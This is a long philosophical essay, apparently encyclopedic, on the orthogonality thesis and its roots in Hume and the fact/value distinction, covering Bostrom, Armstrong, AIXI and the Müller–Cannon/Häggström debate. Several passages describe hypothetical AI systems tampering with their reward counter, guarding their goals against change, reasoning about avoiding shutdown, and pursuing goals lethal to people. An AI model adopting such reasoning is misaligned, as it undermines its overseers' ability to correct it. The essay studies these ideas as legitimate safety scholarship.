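# Reason and Passion, Fact and Value: The Philosophical Background to the Claim That Intelligence and Values Are Separable

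## The separability claim and the four philosophical claims behind it

The separability claim is the view that an agent's skill at reaching goals does not determine what its goals are. On this view, a very clever agent could care about justice, about stamps, or only about the number of grains of sand on one beach. Philosophers and computer scientists now argue about the claim mostly in connection with artificial intelligence, because it bears on whether a machine much cleverer than people would therefore be good. Writers often trace the claim to David Hume (1711–1776), who separated reason from the passions (his word for desires and emotions), and to the distinction between facts and values, which some credit to Immanuel Kant (1724–1804).

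The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." An agent's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". The "more or less" allows for exceptions that Bostrom regards as minor. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

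### Intelligence and final goals

A car's route planner illustrates what "intelligence" and "values" mean here. The program uses a map with travel times and a method for comparing routes to find the quickest way to the destination the driver enters. If the driver changes the destination from a hospital to a racecourse, the map and the search method stay the same. An update with new roads and live traffic makes the program better at finding the way to either place, but doesn't change the destination.

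Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which philosophers also call instrumental rationality. In everyday speech the word often covers more, such as good judgement about what is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence only in Bostrom's narrower sense.

The destination corresponds to the final goal, or ultimate end, which an agent pursues for its own sake. The ring road and the ferry are only instrumental goals. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives money as an everyday example of an instrumental goal, since people want it for what it can buy. The comparison with a route planner explains the thesis but does not support it, because engineers built the planner to take the destination as a separate entry, and whether a mind's goals are separate from its reasoning in the same way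 is the point in dispute.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible at all, including agents very different from human beings. Many people expect intelligence and good values to go together. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, and grants that it makes a link between intellect and moral insight look plausible. But this pattern is among human beings, who share a biology and much of their upbringing. The thesis also leaves open how hard any possible agent would be to make. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence (a system far beyond human intelligence) a goal of their choosing.

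### Four claims

People who defend the separability claim by appeal to Hume, or to the distinction between facts and values, may have any of four claims in mind. Philosophers also confuse some of these claims. Dodd and Stern-Gillet (1995) complained in *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy* that the ideas in their title had become so familiar that the differences between them had blurred.

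The *claim about motivation* is that no belief moves an agent to act without a desire that the belief did not produce by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who believes that an antibiotic will cure a certain infection. She may have no motivation to take it, but she will take it if she also wants to be well and believes she has the infection. The entry adds that, instead of wanting to be well, she might judge that she ought to treat the infection for her own good. The dispute is about whether such a judgement could motivate her without a separate desire. Michael Smith is a prominent modern defender of the claim, while Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon reject it.

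The *claim about ends* is that reason neither requires nor forbids any ultimate end. Suppose a man wants, above everything and for its own sake, to own a copy of every bus timetable ever printed. Reasoning can show him that he has miscounted his collection, or that writing to the bus companies would work better than searching flea markets. If the claim is true, no reasoning can show that the aim itself is a mistake. Philosophers usually link this claim with Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions.

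The *claim about inference* is that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. An engineer who reports that a bridge will fall under the next heavy lorry has not proved that the council ought to close it. The proof also needs a premise that contains an "ought", such as "councils ought to prevent avoidable deaths". R. M. Hare named the principle "Hume's Law" in 1952. Dodd and Stern-Gillet exempt any "ought" that only tells people how to get what they already want, as in "you ought to take the earlier train if you want a seat".

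The *claim about content* is that every evaluative judgement divides into a factual description and a separate evaluation. "That was a cruel remark", for example, would combine a description (the person who made the remark meant to hurt someone and enjoyed it) with the judge's disapproval. A. J. Ayer held a version of this claim in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that saying someone acted wrongly in stealing money adds no fact to the report of the theft and only expresses the speaker's disapproval. "Cruel" is harder for him to explain than "wrongly" because it expresses what philosophers call a thick concept, one that seems to describe and evaluate at once. Critics of the claim doubt that anyone could state the purely descriptive part of such a concept.

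Each of these claims, if true, would rule out one way that greater intelligence might lead to better goals. Imagine a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and suppose that it learns more and more about the world. The claim about motivation implies that no fact it learns could by itself move it to stop. The claim about ends implies that it could not discover that paperclip-making is an irrational thing to live for, and the claim about inference implies that it could not deduce from the facts it knows that it ought to stop. If the claim about content is true, the machine could learn the descriptive part of the meaning of words like "cruel" without coming to share the outlook of the people who use them.

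The LessWrong post *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* reports a common argument from the gap between "is" and "ought" to the orthogonality thesis. The argument is that facts link up into plans by themselves, while moral justification enters only through an arbitrary axiom, so a superintelligence could do without it. The post accepts this for an agent's final goal but doubts it for the way the agent pursues that goal. The argument is too quick even for the final goal, because the gap concerns only what can be deduced from facts, and an agent might acquire a new goal in some other way.

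### Why none of the four follows from the others

The four claims are logically independent if, for each one, there is a consistent position that rejects it and accepts the other three.

A psychologist might hold that believing there is a snake in the grass creates a wish to be elsewhere, without depending on any earlier desire. She would then reject the claim about motivation, but she could still accept that the wish is neither reasonable nor unreasonable, that no "ought" follows from the fact that there is a snake, and that "dangerous brute" combines a description with a separate attitude of dislike.

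Smith keeps the claim about motivation but has spent decades trying to avoid the claim about ends. In *The Moral Problem* he offered an account of how reason can criticise an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up that account and looks for a better one in the metaphysics of agency, the theory of what it is to be an agent. He may fail again, but his project is consistent, because the claim that action always needs a desire does not entail that all desires are equally reasonable. He also does not need to derive an "ought" from an "is", or to deny that evaluations have a descriptive part.

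The claim about inference can also be false while the other three are true. John Searle argued that, by the meaning of "promise", anyone who promises to do something ought, in suitable circumstances, to do it. If he is right, an "ought" follows from the plain fact that Jones promised to pay. (Dodd and Stern-Gillet set such cases aside because they take them to result from linguistic rules and not to affect Hume's main point.) Someone who accepts Searle's argument can still hold that Jones breaks no rule of reason if he cares nothing for promises, and that his belief that he ought to pay will not then move him. They can also keep the claim about content, provided that it concerns only the parts of a judgement's meaning. If "separate evaluation" is instead taken to mean that no description ever entails an evaluation, the claim about content includes much of the claim about inference, and the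 two are no longer independent.

Finally, a philosopher may think that the descriptive meaning of "cruel" cannot be separated from its evaluative meaning and still defend Hume's Law. She counts "the remark was cruel" as an evaluative premise, so an "ought" that follows from it does not follow from facts alone. She can also accept that a person who aims at cruelty makes no error of reasoning, and that recognizing cruelty motivates only people who already object to it.

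Arithmetic also shows that the claim about inference can apply where the claim about content does not. Someone who means addition by the plus sign ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, though he may slip and give another number. Saul Kripke used the example to argue that what a person means by a sign settles how he ought to answer, and that no fact about how he is disposed to answer can replace this "ought". Dodd and Stern-Gillet point out that the gap between "is" and "ought" applies here, but that it would be a mistake to apply the distinction between facts and values.

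Kant rejects two of the four claims, since he holds that reason condemns some ends and that it can move people to act. He still denies that "ought" follows from "is". These views are consistent because that denial only rules out facts as the source of an "ought", and Kant finds the source in reason. Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about practical reason* (2012, first published in 1986) describes the Kantian approach as the attempt to explain ethical judgements by rational standards that apply directly to conduct or deliberation.

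Korsgaard also raises a difficulty for relying on the claim about motivation alone. *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* (Mason 2005) describes her distinction between "motivational skepticism", the doubt that reason by itself can move anyone, and "content skepticism", the doubt that formal principles of reason can by themselves guide choice. (Her "content" is unrelated to the claim about content; her content skeptic is close to someone who accepts the claim about ends.) She argues that Hume's case for motivational skepticism presupposes content skepticism. If she is right, Hume's argument cannot persuade a Kantian, because it depends on a premise the Kantian rejects. The claims remain logically independent, since she objects to the support for the claim about motivation, not to its consistency with other views.

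### Realism, cognitivism and internalism

Metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether any of them are true, supplies three more terms. Moral realists think that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise", which purports to report a fact just as "Nyx is a black cat" does. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this position minimal realism and distinguishes it from robust realism, which adds that the moral facts are objective. Robust realism matters most for the separability claim, because it implies that if cruelty is wrong, it is wrong whatever attitude any person or machine takes towards it.

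Moral cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. All realists are cognitivists, but so are error theorists such as J. L. Mackie, who thought that people who make moral claims mean to state facts, but that no such facts exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences typically express attitudes more like desire, approval or disapproval than beliefs. In the philosophical literature on AI, Olle Häggström uses "cognitivism" differently, for the stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth.

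Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Present-day internalists allow that depression, weakness of will or a stronger desire can defeat this motive. Externalists think moral judgement motivates people only together with something else, such as a desire to do what is right. The test case is the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements but is entirely unmoved by them. Externalists accept that such a person is possible, while internalists typically reply that the person's judgements are insincere or that the person has not mastered moral concepts.

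Internalism is compatible with the claim about motivation. Bromwich (2013) observes that internalism can hold whether a moral judgement is a belief or a state more like a desire. A non-cognitivist can therefore easily accept both internalism and the claim about motivation, since on her account a person who judges an act right already has the motivating attitude. Accepting both is harder for cognitivists, who have to explain how a belief alone could guarantee a motive.

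Metaethicists disagree on these questions. Dung cites their responses to the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. They split almost evenly on internalism, with 41% favouring it and 45% favouring externalism.

A moral realist can accept the separability claim, because it is about which agents could exist and doesn't imply that all values are equally good. A realist can think that a universe full of paperclips would be objectively worthless and that an extremely intelligent agent could still work towards one. Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts which move everyone who fully understands them, since an agent could have flawless means-end reasoning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them fully. Dung describes an agent that is better than any human at saying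 what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers, but has no motive to act accordingly. Internalists can accept Bostrom's agent because it never makes the moral judgement. Dung's agent is an amoralist, and internalists must deny that its statements about what it ought to do are sincere moral judgements.

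## How the separability claim is argued, and how much it borrows from Hume

Bostrom opens his case for the orthogonality thesis by warning against picturing artificial minds as people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but he points out that their brains had the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. Human minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, and a social one might also care about its reputation. An artificial mind has no evolutionary history and need not care about any of these things. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine that only calculates the digits of pi than one with human values.

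These remarks remove a reason to expect clever machines to want what people want, but they don't show that a clever machine could want almost anything. Bostrom relies on a short argument about planning to show that. He argues that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal, much as a route planner can find a route to any destination.

### Where Hume comes in

Bostrom uses Hume to answer one objection, which *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls the "motivating belief objection". According to this objection, some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. If more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, a sufficiently intelligent agent will acquire the motivating ones, which would require it to have some goals and rule out others. The objection is most threatening when combined with moral realism, because the motivating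 beliefs might then include beliefs about what is right.

If the claim about motivation is true, no belief motivates by itself, and this argument fails at its first step. But Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis "does not presuppose" Hume's view, and he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

A strong enough desire might outweigh the motivating belief. Suppose a machine wants to count the sand on a beach and learns that its digging kills crabs. This belief might give it some motive to stop, but it will carry on if its desire to count is much stronger. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* suggests that a staunch moral realist would probably reject this, on the grounds that moral beliefs override everything else. Bostrom also has to assume that the belief doesn't weaken the desire. People who find out how sausages are made sometimes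 lose their appetite for them, and if moral beliefs worked the same way, they could remove even a strong desire.

Alternatively, an agent might become extremely intelligent without forming the motivating beliefs. A machine that manipulates people needs accurate beliefs about what they call cruel, but it may not need to believe that cruelty is wrong. The blog post treats this reply as harder to defeat and compares it with Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival and so does not guarantee minds that form true beliefs. An agent might likewise become skilled at getting what it wants without forming true beliefs on every subject. Human designers would presumably try to build machines that form true beliefs, but Bostrom's claim requires only that a highly intelligent machine could lack true moral beliefs.

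Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that an intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it functions as a belief or a desire, in which case a theory about what beliefs can do would not apply to it. Such a system is hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what counts as a belief. Any system that plans far ahead must store information about its surroundings and use it to choose what to do, and many philosophers would call that a belief. The suggestion also gives the thesis little independent support, because Bostrom has to suppose that someone could build the system to pursue any given goal, which is what the thesis claims.

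Bostrom thus shows that a defender of the thesis need not be a Humean, but he does not show that any of the three possibilities is real. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his arguments have the form "one could believe X", where X may well be false.

Bostrom avoids a second dispute by using the word "intelligence" rather than "rationality". Some philosophers call an agent irrational if it has a sufficiently strange preference, as Derek Parfit did of a man who is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit is right, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He prefers the narrower word because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, whether or not their behaviour is justified. A Kantian who thinks that reason condemns a life of paperclip-making can therefore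 accept the thesis, which does not depend on the claim that reason cannot judge ends.

*The domain of orthogonality* raises a difficulty for this reply. A blind spot limits the goals that an agent can pursue intelligently, even if the agent is still intelligent in general. A machine that could not take in facts about pain might be very good at designing bridges but dangerous as an anaesthetist. The more faculties an agent lacks, the more exceptions the phrase "more or less any final goal" has to allow for.

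### One set of forecasts, two goals

Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, gives a more exact picture of how the same knowledge can serve opposite goals. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, according to how much the agent wants it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the usual definition of the expected utility of a choice: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In symbols, for an action *a* and outcomes *o*,

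EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

A rational agent, on this theory, picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose either of two programs could control a reservoir above a village. Heavy rain may come overnight, and the program in charge must either lower the water now or keep the reservoir full. Lowering it makes room for the rain but wastes water that could have driven the turbines. Both programs use the same forecasts. The village program's only goal is to keep the village dry, and the power program's only goal is to keep as much water as possible for making electricity.

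| Outcome | Probability after lowering | Probability after keeping full | Utility for village program | Utility for power program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village dry, reservoir full | 0.10 | 0.70 | 100 | 100 |
| Village dry, reservoir low | 0.85 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Village flooded, reservoir full | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 100 |

For the village program, lowering the water has an expected utility of 0.10 × 100 + 0.85 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95, and keeping the reservoir full has 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 = 70, so it lowers the water. For the power program, lowering the water has an expected utility of 0.10 × 100 + 0.85 × 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 32, and keeping the reservoir full has 100, so it keeps the reservoir full. Both programs use the same probabilities, and neither makes an arithmetic error.

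Suppose better weather data then show that a full reservoir is certain to flood the village. Keeping it full now scores 0 for the village program but still scores 100 for the power program. Both programs are better informed, but their choices are no closer together.

The example shows that the rule for calculating expected utility puts no limit on the numbers in the last two columns. But like the comparison with a route planner, it relies on the assumption that the goal is a separate parameter, so that an engineer could swap one column for the other without changing the forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, makes this assumption explicit. He writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is "trivially true" of a machine whose designers write its utility function into the program. But a utility function can also be an observer's summary of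 an agent's preferences. An economist could sum up a shopper's choices this way without supposing that her brain contains a replaceable list of utilities. Armstrong notes that human beings and neural networks (programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells) don't have clear and separate utility functions, so he looks for other arguments to cover them.

The example also assumes that the utilities stay fixed while the probabilities change. Müller and Cannon cite Vassend's observation that the formal theory also allows an agent to update its utilities and keep its probabilities fixed. Decision theorists have mostly ignored this possibility, but that does not show that an intelligent agent would never change its goals in response to what it learns.

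Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, explains the thesis by comparing the division between forecasts and utilities to the one between "is" and "ought". In *Orthogonality Thesis*, he thinks that defenders of the thesis need much less than Hume's conclusion. They need only the observation that people can work out some facts without first deciding what is better or worse. Someone can find out whether it is sunny by looking through the window, whatever she thinks of going outside. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on whether an "ought" could ever follow from such facts.

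Yudkowsky suggests that a paperclip maximizer would deal only in questions of fact, namely how many paperclips an action would produce and which action would produce a large number of them. It need not believe that paperclips are good or that human life is worthless, so it would have no disagreement about values with the people it killed. For the same reason, its success would not be evidence that morality lacks a justification. An earlier wording of Yudkowsky's entry linked the thesis to Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. Yudkowsky took from it only that an agent with this preference could still model the world accurately and find effective plans. Someone who thinks the preference deeply irrational could agree, because this is a claim about the agent's abilities.

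### Armstrong's argument from possible machines

Armstrong leaves metaethics aside and treats the thesis as a mainly empirical question about which motivations people could give to a machine. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for agents that want to be less intelligent, and he adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. Some other goals are too complicated to use, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not act sensibly on it. Armstrong therefore restricts the thesis to goals of feasible complexity that do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also says nothing about how easily an agent could move from one combination of goal and intelligence to another. Since anyone can make a clever agent stupider, he only has to argue that highly intelligent agents with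 more or less any such goal could exist.

His first piece of evidence is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Hutter (2003) constructed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining the theory of rational decisions with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. It does not know what sort of world it is in, so it considers every world a computer program could simulate. A program *n* bits long starts with the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so one ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI learns by eliminating programs that conflict with what has happened so far. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, according to the remaining programs.

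AIXI is the best possible agent only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds with these weights, though another agent may do better in a given world. With a bad choice of weights, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI may never come to act optimally in the world it is in.

Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can supply the rewards. To make AIXI pursue paperclips, one rewards it for each paperclip it makes, and its method of learning and choosing stays the same. AIXI is slightly biased towards simple goals because it has to infer the rule behind its rewards and gives simple rules more weight at the start, so it generally needs more evidence to learn a complicated rule. This fits Armstrong's restriction to goals of feasible complexity.

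A more serious limitation is that AIXI pursues the reward signal rather than what the signal measures. It would tamper with the paperclip counter if that were an easier way to get the same reward. Yudkowsky notes that AIXItl, a version with limits on its computing time and program length, can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data, and that redesigning it to pursue the goal of filling its surroundings with huge diamonds would not be easy. AIXI therefore shows that the highest intelligence is compatible with any reward signal, which is less than Armstrong needs.

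*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a much wider range of utility functions, including some for which no best plan exists. Suppose an agent can press a button once and gets 1 − 1/*t* for pressing it at step *t*. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. It is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This is only a small problem for the orthogonality thesis, because an agent that waits a million steps still gets almost 1.

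No one could build AIXI, since no computer can calculate its choices, and Armstrong admits that even the computable variants need enormous resources. He therefore moves from the ideal agent to a possible one by imagining that an AIXI-like designer with some goal G is asked to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve G as well as possible. The thought experiment alone does not prove that such a machine is possible, because if there were no efficient way to pursue G, the designer would fail. Armstrong mainly uses it to show how much a critic has to deny.

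Someone who rejects the thesis for a goal G, he argues, must hold that no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal can exist, and a series of further impossibilities follows:

- A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources could not produce such an algorithm.
- A human society that badly wanted one would fail even after a million years of well-funded work.
- A rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G by its own efforts, and neither could any society of aliens.
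- No course of reward and punishment, and no process of evolution, could produce an efficient agent that pursues G.

Armstrong thinks the claim about a human society's own efforts conflicts with everything we know about human nature. People would certainly make paperclips very effectively if someone paid them enough, but they would want the paperclips only as a means to the money. A critic could accept this and still deny that any intelligent agent could want paperclips for their own sake.

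Armstrong answers this when he discusses machines of human-level intelligence. A person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun does not make him less intelligent. Armstrong proposes to put both the threatener and the person threatened into one program. One part is intelligent and wants to survive, and the other threatens to erase it if the number of paperclips is not rising. The program as a whole would then pursue paperclips. Whether they are its final goal depends on what having a goal means. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and the program passes. A philosopher who thinks that a final goal is something an agent values could say that the intelligent part still wants only to survive.

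For superintelligent machines, he relies on a hypothetical system called an oracle, which accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people could build an oracle, they could connect it to a less intelligent machine with the goal G. That machine would use the oracle to predict the result of each option and choose the one that best served G, so the two together would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. A critic of the thesis must therefore hold that oracles are impossible, or that some goals prevent a machine from using an oracle's answers.

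### Stronger and weaker versions

Bostrom and Armstrong defend a claim about which agents could exist. Yudkowsky distinguishes it from the stronger claim that a machine's pursuit of a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He imagines aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat and sleep. According to the stronger claim, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent who does it for the money. Some goals are impossible for both agents, however much they are paid, such as making the number of apples on a table odd and even at once.

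The stronger claim could be false even if paperclip maximizers are possible. Perhaps a machine could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps that defect would also make it worse at planning. A paid agent without the defect would then outperform it. Yudkowsky expects no such defect, because a machine that judges every change to itself by how many paperclips will result has a reason to keep its goal. He compares it to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. But he also reports that Paul Christiano sees a significant chance that only some goals can remain stable when powerful AI systems reflect on themselves.

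In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) accept that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in some environment, but reject the stronger claim that this is possible in every environment.

Their counterexamples come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by giving her the reward, and since she can foresee this, she has no reason to believe the promise. The machine would do better if it could visibly change its utility function so that it disliked breaking promises. A more intelligent machine is more likely to see this advantage and make the change. Miller and colleagues think that competition among many equally powerful machines struggling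 to survive might push almost all of them towards the same goals, though a machine with no rivals would have no such reason to change.

These examples show that some combinations of intelligence and goals may not last. They don't support the hope that intelligence leads to moral insight, since the machine changes its goal only because the change serves its old goal. If breaking promises or threatening Alice served that goal better, the machine would have the same reason to become an agent that enjoys doing so.

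Defenders of the thesis sometimes move from what is possible to what is likely. According to *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, the possibility version is trivially easy to defend, but people then treat it as proof that AI systems will probably have goals hostile to humans. In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and final goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that the name "orthogonality" misleads some readers, since statisticians often use the word to mean a lack of correlation.

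The post also finds this slide in Armstrong. He argues against "convergence", the claim that all superintelligent machines designed by people would have one of a small set of goals. Someone could reject that claim and still expect most such machines to have similar goals, perhaps because most engineers want their machines to be safe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more cautiously that great skill at means-end reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, so no one should be extremely confident about a machine's goals before putting it to use. Critics can also confuse possibility with likelihood. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects an absolute separation of intelligence and values because what evolved organisms learn depends on what they need to survive, but this is evidence about the minds that evolution has produced, not about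 every mind that could exist.

### Whether the definition makes the thesis trivial

A critic may object that if "intelligence" just means skill at reaching goals, then it obviously leaves the choice of goals open. Armstrong anticipates this objection and admits that people who reject moral realism may find the thesis too obvious to need a defence. He defends it anyway because others deny it. A. Kornai, for example, starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others. Such disagreement explains why the thesis is worth stating, but it doesn't show that the thesis is more than trivial, since people sometimes deny trivial truths.

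A better answer is that separate definitions do not guarantee that two things can exist separately. One can define a swimmer's speed without mentioning lungs, but no one can swim fast with tiny lungs. Similarly, a machine might need some other capacity to be extremely good at planning, and that capacity might affect its goals. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* gives the example that it might be impossible, or much harder, to predict social behaviour without a real sense of social responsibility. If so, this would limit the goals that highly intelligent agents could have, even though Bostrom's definition of intelligence mentions only prediction and planning. The thesis is therefore not true by definition, except for machines that receive their goals as a separate part of the program.

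Yudkowsky insists that he means the thesis to be true in practice. If machines with unkind goals turned out to have special trouble keeping those goals as they improved themselves, he would count this as evidence against the thesis and would not redefine the task to hide the problem.

Critics also cannot refute the separability claim through their definition of intelligence. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* observes that philosophers often call someone irrational for wanting above all to count blades of grass, while economists ask only whether he pursues his aims consistently. A critic could follow the philosophers' usage and refuse to call a paperclip maximizer intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that a machine that can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture the energy of a star) is equally powerful whatever anyone calls it.

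### Instrumental and general intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it can support the usual argument that AI might destroy humanity. They reconstruct this argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is plausible only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, and the second only if it means instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrower sense. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

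Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using general intelligence throughout. Human beings, who have general intelligence, sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Someone whose parents had brought him up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of his life. Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligent machine should be able to do the same, so it is no longer credible that any level of intelligence could go with any goal. The human evidence does not support this conclusion. It shows that some generally intelligent agents revise their goals, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that others could exist that do not. The evidence is more relevant to how likely a dangerous machine is.

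Müller and Cannon then try using instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs that play the board game Go already beat every human player and threaten no one, because they cannot think about anything except the game. A more dangerous program would have to realize that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could realize this could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They see no principled way to include the first kind of thinking and exclude the second.

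Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The thoughts about robbery and the off switch help the program win, and Häggström sees no clear example of a kind of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He also thinks the program could consider whether to keep its promises, but being able to consider a claim does not mean accepting it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

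Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, though he regards it as an open question how often it would. To decide whether to switch from making paperclips to preserving ecosystems, the machine would need a standard for comparing the two goals. Its goal at that moment is still to make paperclips, so it would choose whichever goal leads to more of them, which would usually be the one it already has. He describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer unless it adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximizer would then adopt the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

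This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, at least for a machine that judges everything by its present goal. Thinking about the off switch helps such a machine win at Go, while doubting the value of Go usually does not. Häggström is less convincing when he argues that the machine would reject moral claims because they are false. He says that to a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer victories, so it is false that killing everyone has negative utility if the number of victories stays the same. But someone who says that killing everyone is bad is not making a claim about Go, and redefining the words does not show that the original claim is false.

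Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might rescue the argument for risk. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They object that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption. The orthogonality thesis does not need it, since a machine could pursue an objectively worthless goal. The second assumption, which is Humean, is that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and still have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon doubt that moral insight without motivation is possible, and add that anyone who assumes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. However, such a machine would be an example of what the thesis says is possible, a highly intelligent agent with a bad goal.

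The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine could not rise above its concern with paperclips and recognize a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must all along have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, rather than simply making paperclips. He later admitted that this reply has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a machine can have a stable, narrow final goal. He says that assumption would be false if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

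## Hume's argument that reason serves the passions

Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher of the generation before Hume, believed in moral truths of roughly this kind. According to Mason, he thought that reason perceives unchanging facts about how it is fitting to behave, and that denying them is as irrational as asserting an obvious contradiction. Hume attacked such views in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), starting from a claim about motives that he defends in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will* (Treatise 2.3.3).

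In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume says that most people picture reason and passion as in conflict, and call a person virtuous to the extent that reason wins. Mattey, in his notes on the section, traces this picture back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as the most prominent champions of reason. Hume argues that no such conflict occurs, because reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion in deciding what someone does.

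### What reason can do

Hume thinks reason can only compare ideas, as in mathematics, or trace causes and effects. He expects nobody to claim that comparing ideas alone ever causes an action. His example is a merchant who adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what single sum would settle the debt. The arithmetic affects what the merchant does only by helping him judge causes and effects.

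Reasoning about causes plays a larger part in action, but Hume denies that it supplies the impulse. Someone who expects pain or pleasure from a thing feels averse or attracted to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever she believes will bring the thing about or prevent it. For example, a woman with toothache wants the pain to stop, learns that a dentist could stop it, and comes to want an appointment. If she had learned that an hour's rest would cure it, she would have wanted to lie down. Her reasoning changes what she does, but the impulse comes from the prospect of pain. Hume adds that a causal connection cannot matter to people who are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Learning what makes a certain moss turn brown would not move her to act if she cared about neither the browning nor its cause.

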